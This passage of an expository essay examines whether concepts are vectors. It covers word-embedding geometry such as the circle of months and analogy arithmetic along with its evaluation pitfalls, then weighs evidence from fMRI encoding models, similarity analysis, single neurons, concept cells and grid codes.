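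Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that this procedure factorizes a PMI table without constructing it. Suppose a pair occurs *n* times in the text, and chance would produce it *m* times. The program then meets it *n* times as a real pair and about *k·m* times as a false one, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is *n*/(*n* + *k·m*). Setting the program's estimate equal to this value gives

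*w·c* = log(*n*/*m*) − log *k* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

With *k* = 5, "cat" and "fur" have 3 real pairs and 10 false ones, so the ideal dot product is log(3/10) = −1.20, which is 0.41 − 1.61.

The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its ideal value, but in practice they don't. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with *k* = 1, it missed the best possible value of its training objective by 31 per cent with 100 dimensions and by 7 per cent with 1,000. When word2vec can't fit every pair, it gives more weight to frequent ones, while singular value decomposition weights all entries equally. Word2vec did better on analogies, and singular value decomposition did at least as well on similarity. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the difference in weighting explains word2vec's advantage on analogies.

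GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues published in 2014, fits the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts directly. These methods differ in how they weight the counts and find a solution, but they all get their geometry from the same kind of counts.

### Why the months form a circle

In word embeddings, the names of the months lie in calendar order around a circle, and researchers have found the same circle inside language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often months occur together in text. That frequency depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are in the calendar, so January and February occur together about as often as November and December. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount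 barely changes how often they occur together.

An example with the four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose each season has an association score of 4 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and −2 with the opposite one. Factorization looks for patterns that assign one number to each season, such as winter 1, spring 0, summer −1 and autumn 0. Multiplying each of these numbers by winter's score with that season and adding the results gives winter a new number, 4×1 + 1×0 + (−2)×(−1) + 1×0 = 6. The same calculation gives summer −6 and leaves spring and autumn at 0, so the new pattern is the original multiplied by 6. A pattern that this calculation only multiplies by a number is an eigenvector, and that number is its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

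The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 6. The faster alternation (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0, so it contributes nothing. A constant pattern has eigenvalue 4, but it gives every season the same number, so subtracting the average position removes it. That leaves the two patterns with eigenvalue 6 as coordinates. They put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), four points in order around a circle.

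The two patterns are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points, and the same argument works for twelve months. With translation symmetry, the months *g* places before and after month *m* get the same weight, and

cos(θ(*m* + *g*)) + cos(θ(*m* − *g*)) = 2 cos(θ*g*) · cos(θ*m*)

so a weighted sum of a wave's values is again the same wave, only scaled. Association falls smoothly as the gap grows, which gives the slowest wave the largest eigenvalue. That wave completes one cycle a year, and its cosine and sine versions place the months 30 degrees apart. Faster waves come next and make the circle ripple in further dimensions.

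The same theory predicts an open curve for years of history, which don't wrap around, and a curved sheet for the American states. Karkada and colleagues found both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down there. The theory predicts the shape and relative size of the waves better than their absolute size, because it assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues, and real tables have many.

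Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from calendars and lists in which one month follows another. They took a table of associations between the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and set every month's association with every month to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. They then factorized the table into 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the removed associations.

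The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", "beach" does the reverse, and thousands of other words are also associated with the time of year. The researchers had erased only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and the seasonal pattern in the rest was strong enough to restore each month's position. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. A word's position therefore depends on how it relates to the whole vocabulary.

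*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any symmetry that forms a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. For the months of the year, the transformations are shifts along the calendar. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the average association at each gap between months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the month table. The predicted positions matched the learned ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months' labels.

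Their new test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing a chord moves all its notes by the same interval, and inverting it turns major into minor. If the association between two chords depends only on how these operations relate them, 19 numbers should describe the whole table of associations. They accounted for 82 per cent of its variation. The theory then predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor, and the learned vectors matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

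For stars and other objects in the sky, the corresponding symmetry is rotation in three dimensions, and the predicted shape is a sphere with ripples. The average cosine for four astronomy books, totaling 131,000 words, was only 0.55. Storan and colleagues calculate that even a perfect sphere would score about the same with so little text, so this result is compatible with the theory but provides little support for it.

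Together these studies explain where the shapes come from and limit what one can infer from the shapes. Factorizing a table of word counts produces a circle of months, so finding such a circle in a language model is not enough to show that the model can reason about the calendar.

### Words with several senses

Karkada and colleagues had to leave out May when they looked for the circle of months in their word embeddings, because "may" is usually a verb and its vector lies away from the other months. When an embedding gives each word a single vector, that vector mixes the word's senses in proportion to how often each occurs, and no choice of dimensions can separate them by position alone.

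Contextual embeddings avoid this because a transformer computes them separately for each occurrence of a word. When Karkada and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 the sentence "The month of the year is May", the vector for "May" took its place among those for the other months. The arrangement of the months also became more circular from layer to layer, as the model used the context to determine the word's meaning. Their theory covers fixed word embeddings and does not yet explain this process.

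But a contextual vector also changes when the sense stays the same. "Bat" gets different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about vampires, so someone looking for a single vector for the concept must choose one or combine them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this choice by starting from descriptions instead of words. They gave the language model LLaMA 3 descriptions paired with the words they describe, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They then took the vector from which the model would predict the missing word. When given 24 of these pairs, the model produced the intended word 89 per cent of the time.

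If this vector represents the concept, it should not depend much on which examples precede it. Xu and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among all the concepts under different sets of examples. The pattern from a single example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern from 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. The relations between concepts became nearly stable as the number of examples grew, although every vector still depended on its context.

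### Predicting human judgments

The vectors discussed so far give one overall similarity for each pair of words, but people can also compare things in a particular respect. *Semantic projection* (2018), an early version of a study that Gabriel Grand and colleagues published in 2022, extracts such comparisons from ordinary word embeddings. To rank animals by size, one draws a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "big" and measures how far along it each animal falls:

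score(*w*) = *w* · (big − small) / |big − small|

Suppose "small" is at (0, 1) and "big" is at (3, 5). The line from "small" to "big" has direction (3, 4) and length 5. A horse at (5, 5) scores (15 + 20)/5 = 7 for size, and a wasp at (4, −2) scores (12 − 8)/5 = 0.8. If "safe" is at (1, 3) and "dangerous" is at (5, 0), the line for danger has direction (4, −3) and length 5, and the horse scores 1 and the wasp 4.4. The horse therefore ranks above the wasp for size but below it for danger, even though each animal's vector is the same in both comparisons.

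Grand and colleagues report that such scores recover human judgments across a range of categories and properties. Their method is a simple case of the task-specific projections that Piantadosi and colleagues propose. Two words fix the line before anyone looks at the ratings, which leaves little room for distortion. The results therefore show that the embeddings already contain information about size and danger, whereas a projection trained on the ratings might have added that information itself.

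Xu and colleagues tested their description-based vectors on ratings of this kind, such as how fast various animals are. Across 52 pairs of a category and a property, the median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the correlations were above 0.5. The correlation was weakest for the age of clothing. Ratings from two halves of the raters had a median correlation of 0.95, so noise in the ratings explains less than half of the gap between 0.82 and a perfect correlation.

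They also compared their vectors with FastText, a relative of word2vec, and with DeConf, which gives each sense of a word its own vector.

| Test | Language model | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52% | 43% | 50% |
| Sorting objects into categories | 91% | 78% | 85% |

SimLex-999 has proved hard for word embeddings because its word pairs are rated for similarity, and embeddings mostly capture relatedness. This is why FastText's score is so much lower than the correlations of about 0.8 that Günther and colleagues report for word embeddings on other sets.

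In the odd-one-out test, people saw photographs of three objects and picked the one that differed most. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and because people disagree, no model can score above about 68 per cent. The language model's vectors achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing, and FastText's achieved about 30 per cent of it. The language model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, which suggests that text is a poor source of information about them.

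Xu and colleagues sorted objects into categories by averaging the vectors of each category's known members and assigning each new object to the nearest average, in line with prototype theory. An exemplar method did about equally well, so vectors of this kind don't support one theory over the other.

The comparison is not quite fair to the older embeddings. The language model received a definition of each object, while FastText had only the word, and definitions contain some of what people consider when they compare things. The language model had also trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can form these vectors when prompted with descriptions may not use them when it writes ordinary text. Their result supports the geometric claim because distances learned from text predict human judgments, including judgments of pictures, but it does not show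 how the model reaches its answers.

### Analogies as arithmetic

The boldest geometric claim about word vectors concerns relations. In 1973, long before word embeddings, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram. To answer "A is to B as C is to what?", one takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C:

*x* = C + (B − A)

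Suppose "man" is at (1, 2), "woman" at (1, 3) and "king" at (6, 2). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1), and adding this step to "king" gives *x* = (6, 3). If "queen" is at *x*, the four words form a parallelogram. In practice no word is exactly at *x*, so a program picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with *x*.

Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that this arithmetic often gave the right word. Karkada and colleagues describe an explanation that some of them published in 2025, based on attributes that a word either has or lacks. Suppose that being royal adds 3 to a word's PMI with "throne", and being female adds 2 to its PMI with "she", whatever its other attributes. With these two contexts as axes, "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 2), "king" at (3, 0) and "queen" at (3, 2). The four points form a perfect parallelogram. Real attributes are not fully independent, but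 weak dependence between them distorts the parallelogram only a little.

As with the months, the pattern does not depend on the words appearing together. In a 2020 experiment that Karkada and colleagues cite, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence that contained a pair of words from the analogy, such as "king" and "queen", and the arithmetic still worked.

### What the analogy test measures

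Suppose instead that "queen" is at (5, 4). The word nearest to *x* = (6, 3) is then "king", with a cosine of 0.99, followed by "queen" with 0.98. Most programs would still return "queen", because they exclude the three words in the question. That answer would count as correct even though the step from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 2), quite different from the step from "man" to "woman".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured the effect of excluding the question's own words from the possible answers, using word2vec embeddings and the standard analogies that Mikolov's team at Google had compiled. When he allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word to *x* was C in 93 per cent of cases and B in another 5 per cent. The exclusion rule cannot count as evidence about the geometry, even though people also know not to repeat a word from the question.

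With the three words excluded, the method was right 60 per cent of the time. Linzen then tried answering with the nearest neighbour of C, which ignores the relation. This was right 24 per cent of the time overall and 70 per cent of the time for plurals, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". For plurals, even subtracting the step instead of adding it was right 45 per cent of the time.

Reversing the questions also changed the scores, although it changes only the sign of the step. Accuracy fell from 90 to 53 per cent for well-known capitals and from 69 to 17 per cent for American cities and their states. The parallelogram model uses the same step for every pair, so it can represent a relation exactly only if no two words share an answer. If the same step led from both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois, the two cities would need the same vector.

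Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, likewise found that success depends on how similar the words' vectors already are. But proximity doesn't explain all of the success. In Linzen's tests, the methods that ignored the relation did badly on superlatives, where the full method gained much more from the step. The embeddings with the lowest overall accuracy (53 per cent) beat the nearest-neighbour method by the most, 42 percentage points. That larger advantage makes them better evidence for consistent steps than the embeddings with higher scores.

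The choice of relations matters at least as much. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe's accuracy fell from 75 per cent in its original tests to under 30 per cent on a broader set. Those figures come from different studies, but Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, ran both tests on a single GloVe model, which scored 80.4 per cent on the Google set and 28.5 per cent on their broader one. More than half of the Google set's questions about meaning use pairs of countries and capitals, whereas the broader set gives equal weight to 40 relations across its 99,200 questions.

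Their results for vectors from singular value decomposition, which followed the same overall pattern as GloVe's, show how uneven the method is.

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| two-way opposite | up : down | 33% |
| exact synonym | sofa : couch | 16% |
| animal and its sound | dog : bark | 3% |
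| animal and its young | cat : kitten | 2% |
| animal and its shelter | fox : den | 0% |

A typical error was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to …" with "potatoes", as we would expect if the answer depends mainly on closeness to "potato". The explanation based on attributes would also predict some of these failures, because adding the same attribute turns any singular noun into a plural, but no single attribute turns both a fox into a den and a bee into a hive. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing from the vectors, because a method other than adding a fixed step might find it.

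The parallelogram fits people's own analogies no better. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared it with a large collection of human judgments about how similar two relations are, and found that it captured some kinds of relation much better than others. The paper also found that people's judgments violate some of the model's constraints, as Tversky had found for ordinary similarity. If a relation is a step between two points, and the similarity of two relations is the distance or angle between their steps, then "cat : kitten" must be exactly as similar to "dog : puppy" as "dog : puppy" is to "cat : kitten". Better word vectors could not remove such constraints, which follow from the geometry. A longer study of the same question, *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020), concluded that the parallelogram alone cannot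 account for how people form even the simplest analogies.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, described in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023), that the steps in an analogy need only have the same direction, not the same length. If "queen" were at (6, 5), the step from "king" would be (0, 3), parallel to the step (0, 1) from "man" to "woman" but three times as long. Earlier tests had found this pattern in popular word embeddings, and the 2023 paper shows that a simple training rule is enough to produce it. The rule moves the vectors of words that occur together closer to each other and moves random pairs apart.

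Under the weaker claim, however, one cannot calculate "queen" by adding and subtracting the vectors for "man", "woman" and "king". These vectors determine the line on which "queen" should lie but not how far along it, so one can only check whether a proposed answer is on the line.

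## Evidence from brain recordings

Any pattern of brain activity is a vector, so we learn nothing about concepts just by finding one. To support the geometric claim, researchers must also show that distances and directions in brain activity correspond to differences in meaning, and that the brain uses these distances and directions.

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. It divides the brain into blocks called voxels, usually a few millimetres wide. In his Collège de France lecture *La représentation vectorielle des mots et des concepts*, Dehaene gives a figure of about 92,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex, so one voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of cells.

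### Predicting activity from word vectors

An encoding model starts with a word's vector and predicts how active each voxel will be. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, scanned nine people as they looked at 60 nouns paired with pictures, six times each. The nouns came from 12 categories, such as tools, insects and vegetables. Each noun's vector had 25 numbers, which recorded how often the noun occurred near 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "ride", in a trillion words of text. For each voxel *v*, a regression then found the 25 weights that brought this sum closest to the observed activity:

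*y*ᵥ(*w*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵥᵢ · *f*ᵢ(*w*)

Here *f*ᵢ(*w*) is the word's value for verb *i*, and *c*ᵥᵢ is the weight for that verb's effect on the voxel. Suppose a noun has the values 0.8 for "eat" and 0.1 for "ride", and a voxel has the weights 2 and −1 for these verbs. Ignoring the other verbs, the predicted activity is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. Swapping the noun's two values gives −0.6.

To test the model, Mitchell and colleagues left out two nouns, trained on the other 58, and predicted the brain images for the missing two. They matched the predicted images to the real ones using cosine similarity. The matches were right 77 per cent of the time on average, and between 68 and 85 per cent for individual participants, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were still right 70 per cent of the time when the training set contained no nouns from the categories of the two test words.

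The model was much worse at telling apart members of the same category, such as celery and corn. Its accuracy on these pairs averaged 62 per cent, and was higher than that for only three of the nine participants. In another test, it ranked 1,001 words by how well each one's predicted image matched a real scan. On average, the correct word ranked above 72 per cent of the list, or about 280 places from the top. So the vectors predicted the category of the thing a person was thinking about much better than the specific thing.

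Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) used continuous speech instead of single nouns in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*. Seven people listened to more than two hours of stories from a radio programme. The researchers represented each word as a vector of how often it occurs near each of 985 common words, so "month" and "week" had similar vectors (correlation 0.74) while "month" and "tall" did not (−0.22). Models fitted using these vectors predicted brain responses to a new ten-minute story in large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex.

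Each voxel now had 985 weights, and Huth and colleagues looked for the directions along which voxels differed most. About four of these directions were shared across participants. The main one had words about people and social life at one end, and words about places, numbers and physical appearance at the other. The third and fourth were hard to interpret. Noise in the scans may hide finer distinctions, but four dimensions are far fewer than a theory of concepts needs. A commentator in Discover magazine observed that the method might separate "child" from "yellow" but would have trouble separating "blue" from "yellow".

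### What a good prediction can hide

A model can predict brain activity for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. If a storyteller speaks faster in emotional passages, for example, a vector that identifies emotional words will also predict the response to fast speech. Huth and colleagues therefore included word rate and speech sounds in the regression, then discarded their contribution to the prediction. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* compares five sets of features for the same purpose, from the sound spectrum to the activations of a GPT language model.

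Time is another confound. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, so a model trained on most of a story can predict activity at the remaining moments well from their timing alone. Testing on a separate story, as Huth and colleagues did, removes this advantage.

The regression is also very flexible. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors to predict responses at 59,421 locations, which required nearly 18 million weights. Such a model can stretch some dimensions of the word vectors and ignore others. An area that responded only to whether a word referred to a person would be easy to predict from word vectors, even though "celery" and "hammer" would produce the same response there. A successful encoding model therefore shows that some directions in the word vectors carry information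 about the brain's response, but not that the brain preserves the distances between words.

Comparing several sets of vectors gives more information than testing one. Xu and colleagues tested whether vectors that LLaMA 3 computed from written descriptions of objects could predict fMRI responses to pictures of the same objects. To separate what each set of vectors contributed, they fitted models with each set alone and with both together. For example, if two sets explain 30 and 25 per cent of the variation in a voxel on their own and 35 per cent together, the first adds 10 percentage points, the second adds 5, and they share 20.

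The language model's vectors explained considerably more of the variation in brain activity than the older FastText embeddings, which explained almost nothing that the language model's vectors didn't. Xu and colleagues also compared the language model's vectors with vectors fitted to human similarity judgments of the objects. The two sets explained much of the same variation, especially in the higher visual areas that respond to kinds of object. The language model's vectors added only a modest amount there, while the vectors from human judgments added more in the early visual areas, which process simple visual properties.

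The language model's vectors also predicted some activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model trained only on text can infer some low-level visual information. They may be right, but the result does not mean that V1 represents concepts. Photographs of aeroplanes usually contain a lot of sky, so a vector for "aeroplane" could predict V1's response to a blue background.

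### Comparing patterns of distance

Representational similarity analysis tests distances more directly, by checking whether items that are far apart in one system are also far apart in another. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to avoid matching each unit of a model with a neuron or voxel.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Researchers record a pattern of activity for each item in one region of the brain and calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. They then calculate the distances between the model's representations of the same items. Suppose three voxels respond to "cat" with (2, 1, 0), to "dog" with (2, 2, 0) and to "hammer" with (0, 1, 3), and a model has the distances in the last column below.

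| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| cat and hammer | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| dog and hammer | 3.7 | 0.8 |

Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the order of the distances, because fMRI may distort their size. If we compare the rows of the table two at a time, the brain and model distances have the same order in two comparisons and the opposite order in one. Kendall's τ, the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. To test whether a result could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the item names many times and recalculate τ each time.

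*Representational maps in the brain* (2024) describes how Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared human fMRI with recordings from single neurons in monkeys, using pictures of the same objects. In the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, responses in both species formed separate clusters for animate and inanimate things.

In its basic form, the method has no weights to fit, so a good match is stronger evidence for the geometric claim than an encoding model that predicts well. But it counts every voxel equally, so it can miss the geometry of meaning if meaning affects only a few voxels and something else affects the rest.

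Dehaene's lecture includes a study of words by Jia-Qing Tong and colleagues (2022), who used 320 nouns in one experiment and 300 in another. Distances between word2vec vectors predicted distances between brain patterns, even after the researchers controlled for ten other properties, such as word length and frequency. In many brain regions, the predictions were better with vectors built from people's ratings of how much 65 kinds of sensory, motor and emotional experience mattered to each word. The two sets of vectors have similar geometries, which helps explain why word2vec works at all, but the distances between brain patterns seem to reflect experience that text captures only partly.

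### Word meaning in single neurons

Researchers can sometimes record individual human neurons during brain surgery. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 awake patients as they listened to sentences. The researchers clustered the words by their word vectors into nine groups, including food, animals, actions and names. Forty-eight of the neurons responded selectively to at least one group. A program used the activity of these 48 neurons to identify the groups of words it had not been trained on. It was correct 36 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

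The responses depended on context. When some of the patients heard the same words in random order, the neurons became less selective. In the larger group of patients, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 on an index from 0 (equal responses to all word groups) to 1 (responses to only one). Responses also differed more between words that sound alike but differ in meaning, such as "sun" and "son", than between words that sound different but have similar meanings, so the neurons were not simply responding to sounds.

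These results show that the cells carry information about meaning, but they do not test whether some meanings are closer together than others. A brain that sorted words into nine categories would allow the same predictions, even if no two categories were closer together than any other two.

In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, while patients listened to stories. Single neurons responded to several unrelated categories of word, whereas most of the selective neurons in the first ten of Jamali's patients responded to only one. Words that were further apart in meaning produced patterns of activity that were further apart across the whole population of neurons.

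That last result held when Franch and colleagues measured meaning with contextual embeddings, but it reversed when they used word2vec. Even with contextual embeddings, it reversed among words that were very close in meaning, so the most similar words had unusually different patterns. Franch and colleagues suggest that this keeps similar words from being confused. If so, distances between patterns in the hippocampus reflect large differences in meaning but not small ones, and a theory that explains fine judgments of similarity by distance would have to rely on distances elsewhere in the brain.

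*Mirror manifolds* (2025) extends this work to conversations between epilepsy patients and healthy partners. It found that hippocampal neurons encode the meanings of both spoken and heard words, in subspaces that partly overlap. A speaker's "my hand" and a listener's "your hand" involve the same general concept but different hands. The shared directions could encode what all hands have in common, and the separate ones could encode who was speaking.

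### Concept cells

Other neurons in the hippocampus and nearby regions appear to respond to a single person or thing. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described these neurons, called concept cells, in 2005. They later reported one that fired when a patient saw a picture of Luke Skywalker, read his name, or heard a man or a woman say it.

The surrounding story seems to make little difference to such cells. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97 per cent responded in the same way to both stories during learning, and all did during recall. Fewer than 1 per cent of the other neurons responded to a particular combination of person and story. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self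 and colleagues found that cells that respond to a noun become active again when the patient reads a pronoun that refers to it. One would expect a mental symbol to behave this way, with the same unit recurring whenever the person thinks about the same thing.

A neuron that responds to only one picture in an experiment may respond to many other things the patient knows, because experiments test only a small sample of them. These findings therefore don't establish a local code, with one neuron or a few dedicated neurons for each concept. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people and things, and a neuron responds to a random 1 in 200 of them, or about 100. If researchers show 100 pictures, the neuron has a 39 per cent chance of responding to at least one. Among such neurons that do respond, 77 per cent will respond to exactly one picture and look like dedicated concept cells.

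Some neurons respond to more than one thing. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026) describes a hippocampal neuron that fired for pictures of an aeroplane and for the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*. It also reports that when patients learn to pair two pictures, a neuron that responded to only one of them can begin responding to both within hours.

A strictly local code is still a vector, with a 1 for the active neuron and a 0 for every other. But every pair of concepts would be the same distance apart, √2, so the code would lose the similarities between concepts, as random vectors do. A code in which concepts share neurons can preserve them. If each concept activates 100 neurons and two concepts share 20 of them, their cosine similarity is 0.2. But in the example of the actor and the aeroplane, the overlap reflects association rather than likeness. The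 same distinction, between relatedness and similarity, applies to word embeddings.

Dehaene gives an anatomical argument against local codes. He uses an estimate of the number of nerve fibres between areas of the human cortex to calculate that only about 1 in 500 neurons in one area sends a signal to any particular other area. A concept that depended on a single neuron would have a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching that area. The chance that at least one neuron connects to it rises to 98 per cent with 2,000 randomly chosen neurons. The evidence best supports the view that concept cells belong to a sparse distributed code, in which each concept activates a small fraction of the neurons and a neuron can respond to more than one concept.

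### Maps and directions

Some experiments test whether the brain uses a coordinate system for concepts. When a rat explores a room, grid cells in its entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fire at places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. A large population of such cells with aligned lattices could therefore produce an fMRI signal that rises and falls six times as the direction of movement turns through a full circle:

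signal = cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of movement and φ is the orientation of the lattice. If φ is 0, the signal is highest for movement at 0 and 60 degrees and lowest at 30.

Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens looked for this signal in 2016 using drawings of birds that differed only in the lengths of their necks and legs. Each bird could be plotted as a point on a plane, with a change in shape as a movement across it. Participants first learned which birds went with which symbols. When they later watched the birds change shape, activity in the entorhinal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex varied with the direction of change in the six-fold pattern.

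This experiment tests geometry more directly than a category decoder does, because the prediction is about directions in a space of possible birds. But fMRI cannot show individual grid cells. Researchers also have to estimate φ from some of the data and test it on the rest, because noise alone will fit a six-fold pattern at some value of φ. And the experimenters built the two-dimensional space, so a grid for neck and leg length does not imply that the brain has one for everyday concepts, which would need many more dimensions.

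Hristos Courellis and colleagues (2024) linked geometry to reasoning. They recorded neurons in epilepsy patients learning which button to press for each of four pictures. The right answers depended on a hidden rule that switched without warning. After a switch, a patient who understood this could infer the new answers for the other pictures from one mistake.

The researchers trained a decoder to tell the two rules apart from the neural activity for some pictures, then tested it on others. Suppose switching rules moves the activity for one picture from (0, 0) to (0, 1). If the switch moves the activity for another picture from (3, 0) to (3, 1), the step is the same, and a decoder trained on the first picture will work on the second. If it instead moves the activity for the second picture from (3, 0) to (4, 0), the decoder will fail, even though the two rules still produce different activity.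 In the hippocampus, decoders worked on new pictures only in sessions where the patients made the inference.

This is the same parallelogram found in word analogies, but here it appears together with a change in what people can do. The result is better evidence for the geometric claim than decoding alone, since a rule could be decoded without a consistent direction. It does not prove that the shared direction causes the inference, because both could come from learning the task well. Xu and colleagues cite similar abstract representations in monkeys and rodents.

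### Learning a concept from a few examples

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky (2022) proposed a theory of how geometry could help someone learn a concept from very few examples. As Dehaene summarises it, the learner already has a high-dimensional space, formed by earlier experience, in which each image is a point. The learner averages the few examples to get a prototype, then applies the prototype rule.

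A simple calculation shows why many dimensions help. Suppose every member of a category lies at distance *R* from the category's centre, in a random direction among *D* dimensions, and the centres of two categories are also *R* apart. The learner sees one example of each category and puts a new item with whichever example is closer. On average, the squared distance to the wrong example is larger by *R*². Because the items are scattered around their centres, this advantage varies from case to case by about 4*R*²/√*D*. The ratio of the advantage to the variation is

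*R*² / (4*R*²/√*D*) = √*D*/4

The learner is right about 81 per cent of the time with 12 dimensions, 93 per cent with 35, and 99 per cent with 100. With many dimensions, the quirks of an individual example are almost at right angles to the difference between the categories, so they rarely cause errors.

Real categories are not spheres, and the full theory also accounts for their overlap and the distance between them. Sorscher and colleagues estimated that object categories spread over about 12 dimensions in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex and about 35 in an artificial network trained on images. They also found that a neuron with inputs from only about 200 cells could classify new objects nearly as well as one with inputs from all the cells.

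This is the clearest account of what distances in the brain could be used for, and it supports a version of prototype theory. However, the classifications came from a mathematical rule applied to the recordings, not from monkeys learning the concepts. They show that a simple mechanism could learn from this geometry, but not whether any part of the brain does. The theory is also about recognizing images, so it does not cover concepts such as "cause" or "even number".

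### Activity that the next area ignores

A decoder can read information that the brain does not use. Suppose two neurons, with activity *a* and *b*, both connect to a muscle that responds to *a* + *b*. The patterns (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same effect on the muscle because both add up to 4. But a decoder that calculates *a* − *b* gets 2 for the first pattern and −2 for the second, so it can distinguish them. Neuroscientists use the term "null space" for the directions in which activity can change without affecting the next stage.

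Brain activity can change in some directions without affecting the muscles or brain areas it feeds into. Dehaene describes a 2014 study in which Matthew Kaufman and colleagues recorded from the motor areas of monkeys that were about to move. The activity was 3 to 8 times larger in directions that did not affect the muscles than in directions that did. This would let the monkey prepare a movement without starting it. Other researchers found in 2019 that only some patterns of activity in one cortical area affect the next area.

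These studies provide strong evidence that directions matter, because the same amount of activity has different effects depending on its direction. But they concern movements and signals between brain areas, not concepts. For word meanings, researchers have mostly shown that brain activity contains information about them, without identifying what other parts of the brain do with it. To test whether the brain uses a particular direction, researchers could push activity along it and see whether the person's judgments change as predicted. They do this routinely with language models, where they can set every activation, but they have no comparable control over a human brain.

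### Which language of thought the brain could run

Evidence about neurons also bears on the rival view, the language of thought hypothesis. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini separates versions of the hypothesis by the machinery they need. The least demanding version holds only that some mental states represent things in a language-like way. Fodor's version, which Piccinini calls Classical, adds that the brain processes these representations digitally, as an ordinary computer processes strings of symbols. A Nonclassical version keeps the claim that the brain computes over language-like representations but drops the claim that the computation is digital.

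Supporters of the Classical version can reply that neurons only implement thought, so a theory of its algorithms need not mention them. Piccinini answers that Marr's three levels leave out the computational architecture, the arrangement of processors and memory that runs an algorithm. An algorithm that looks up symbols by their address, for example, cannot run in a brain without addressable memory, so facts about neurons limit which theories of thought could be true. Piccinini argues that neuroscientists already know enough to rule out the Classical version.

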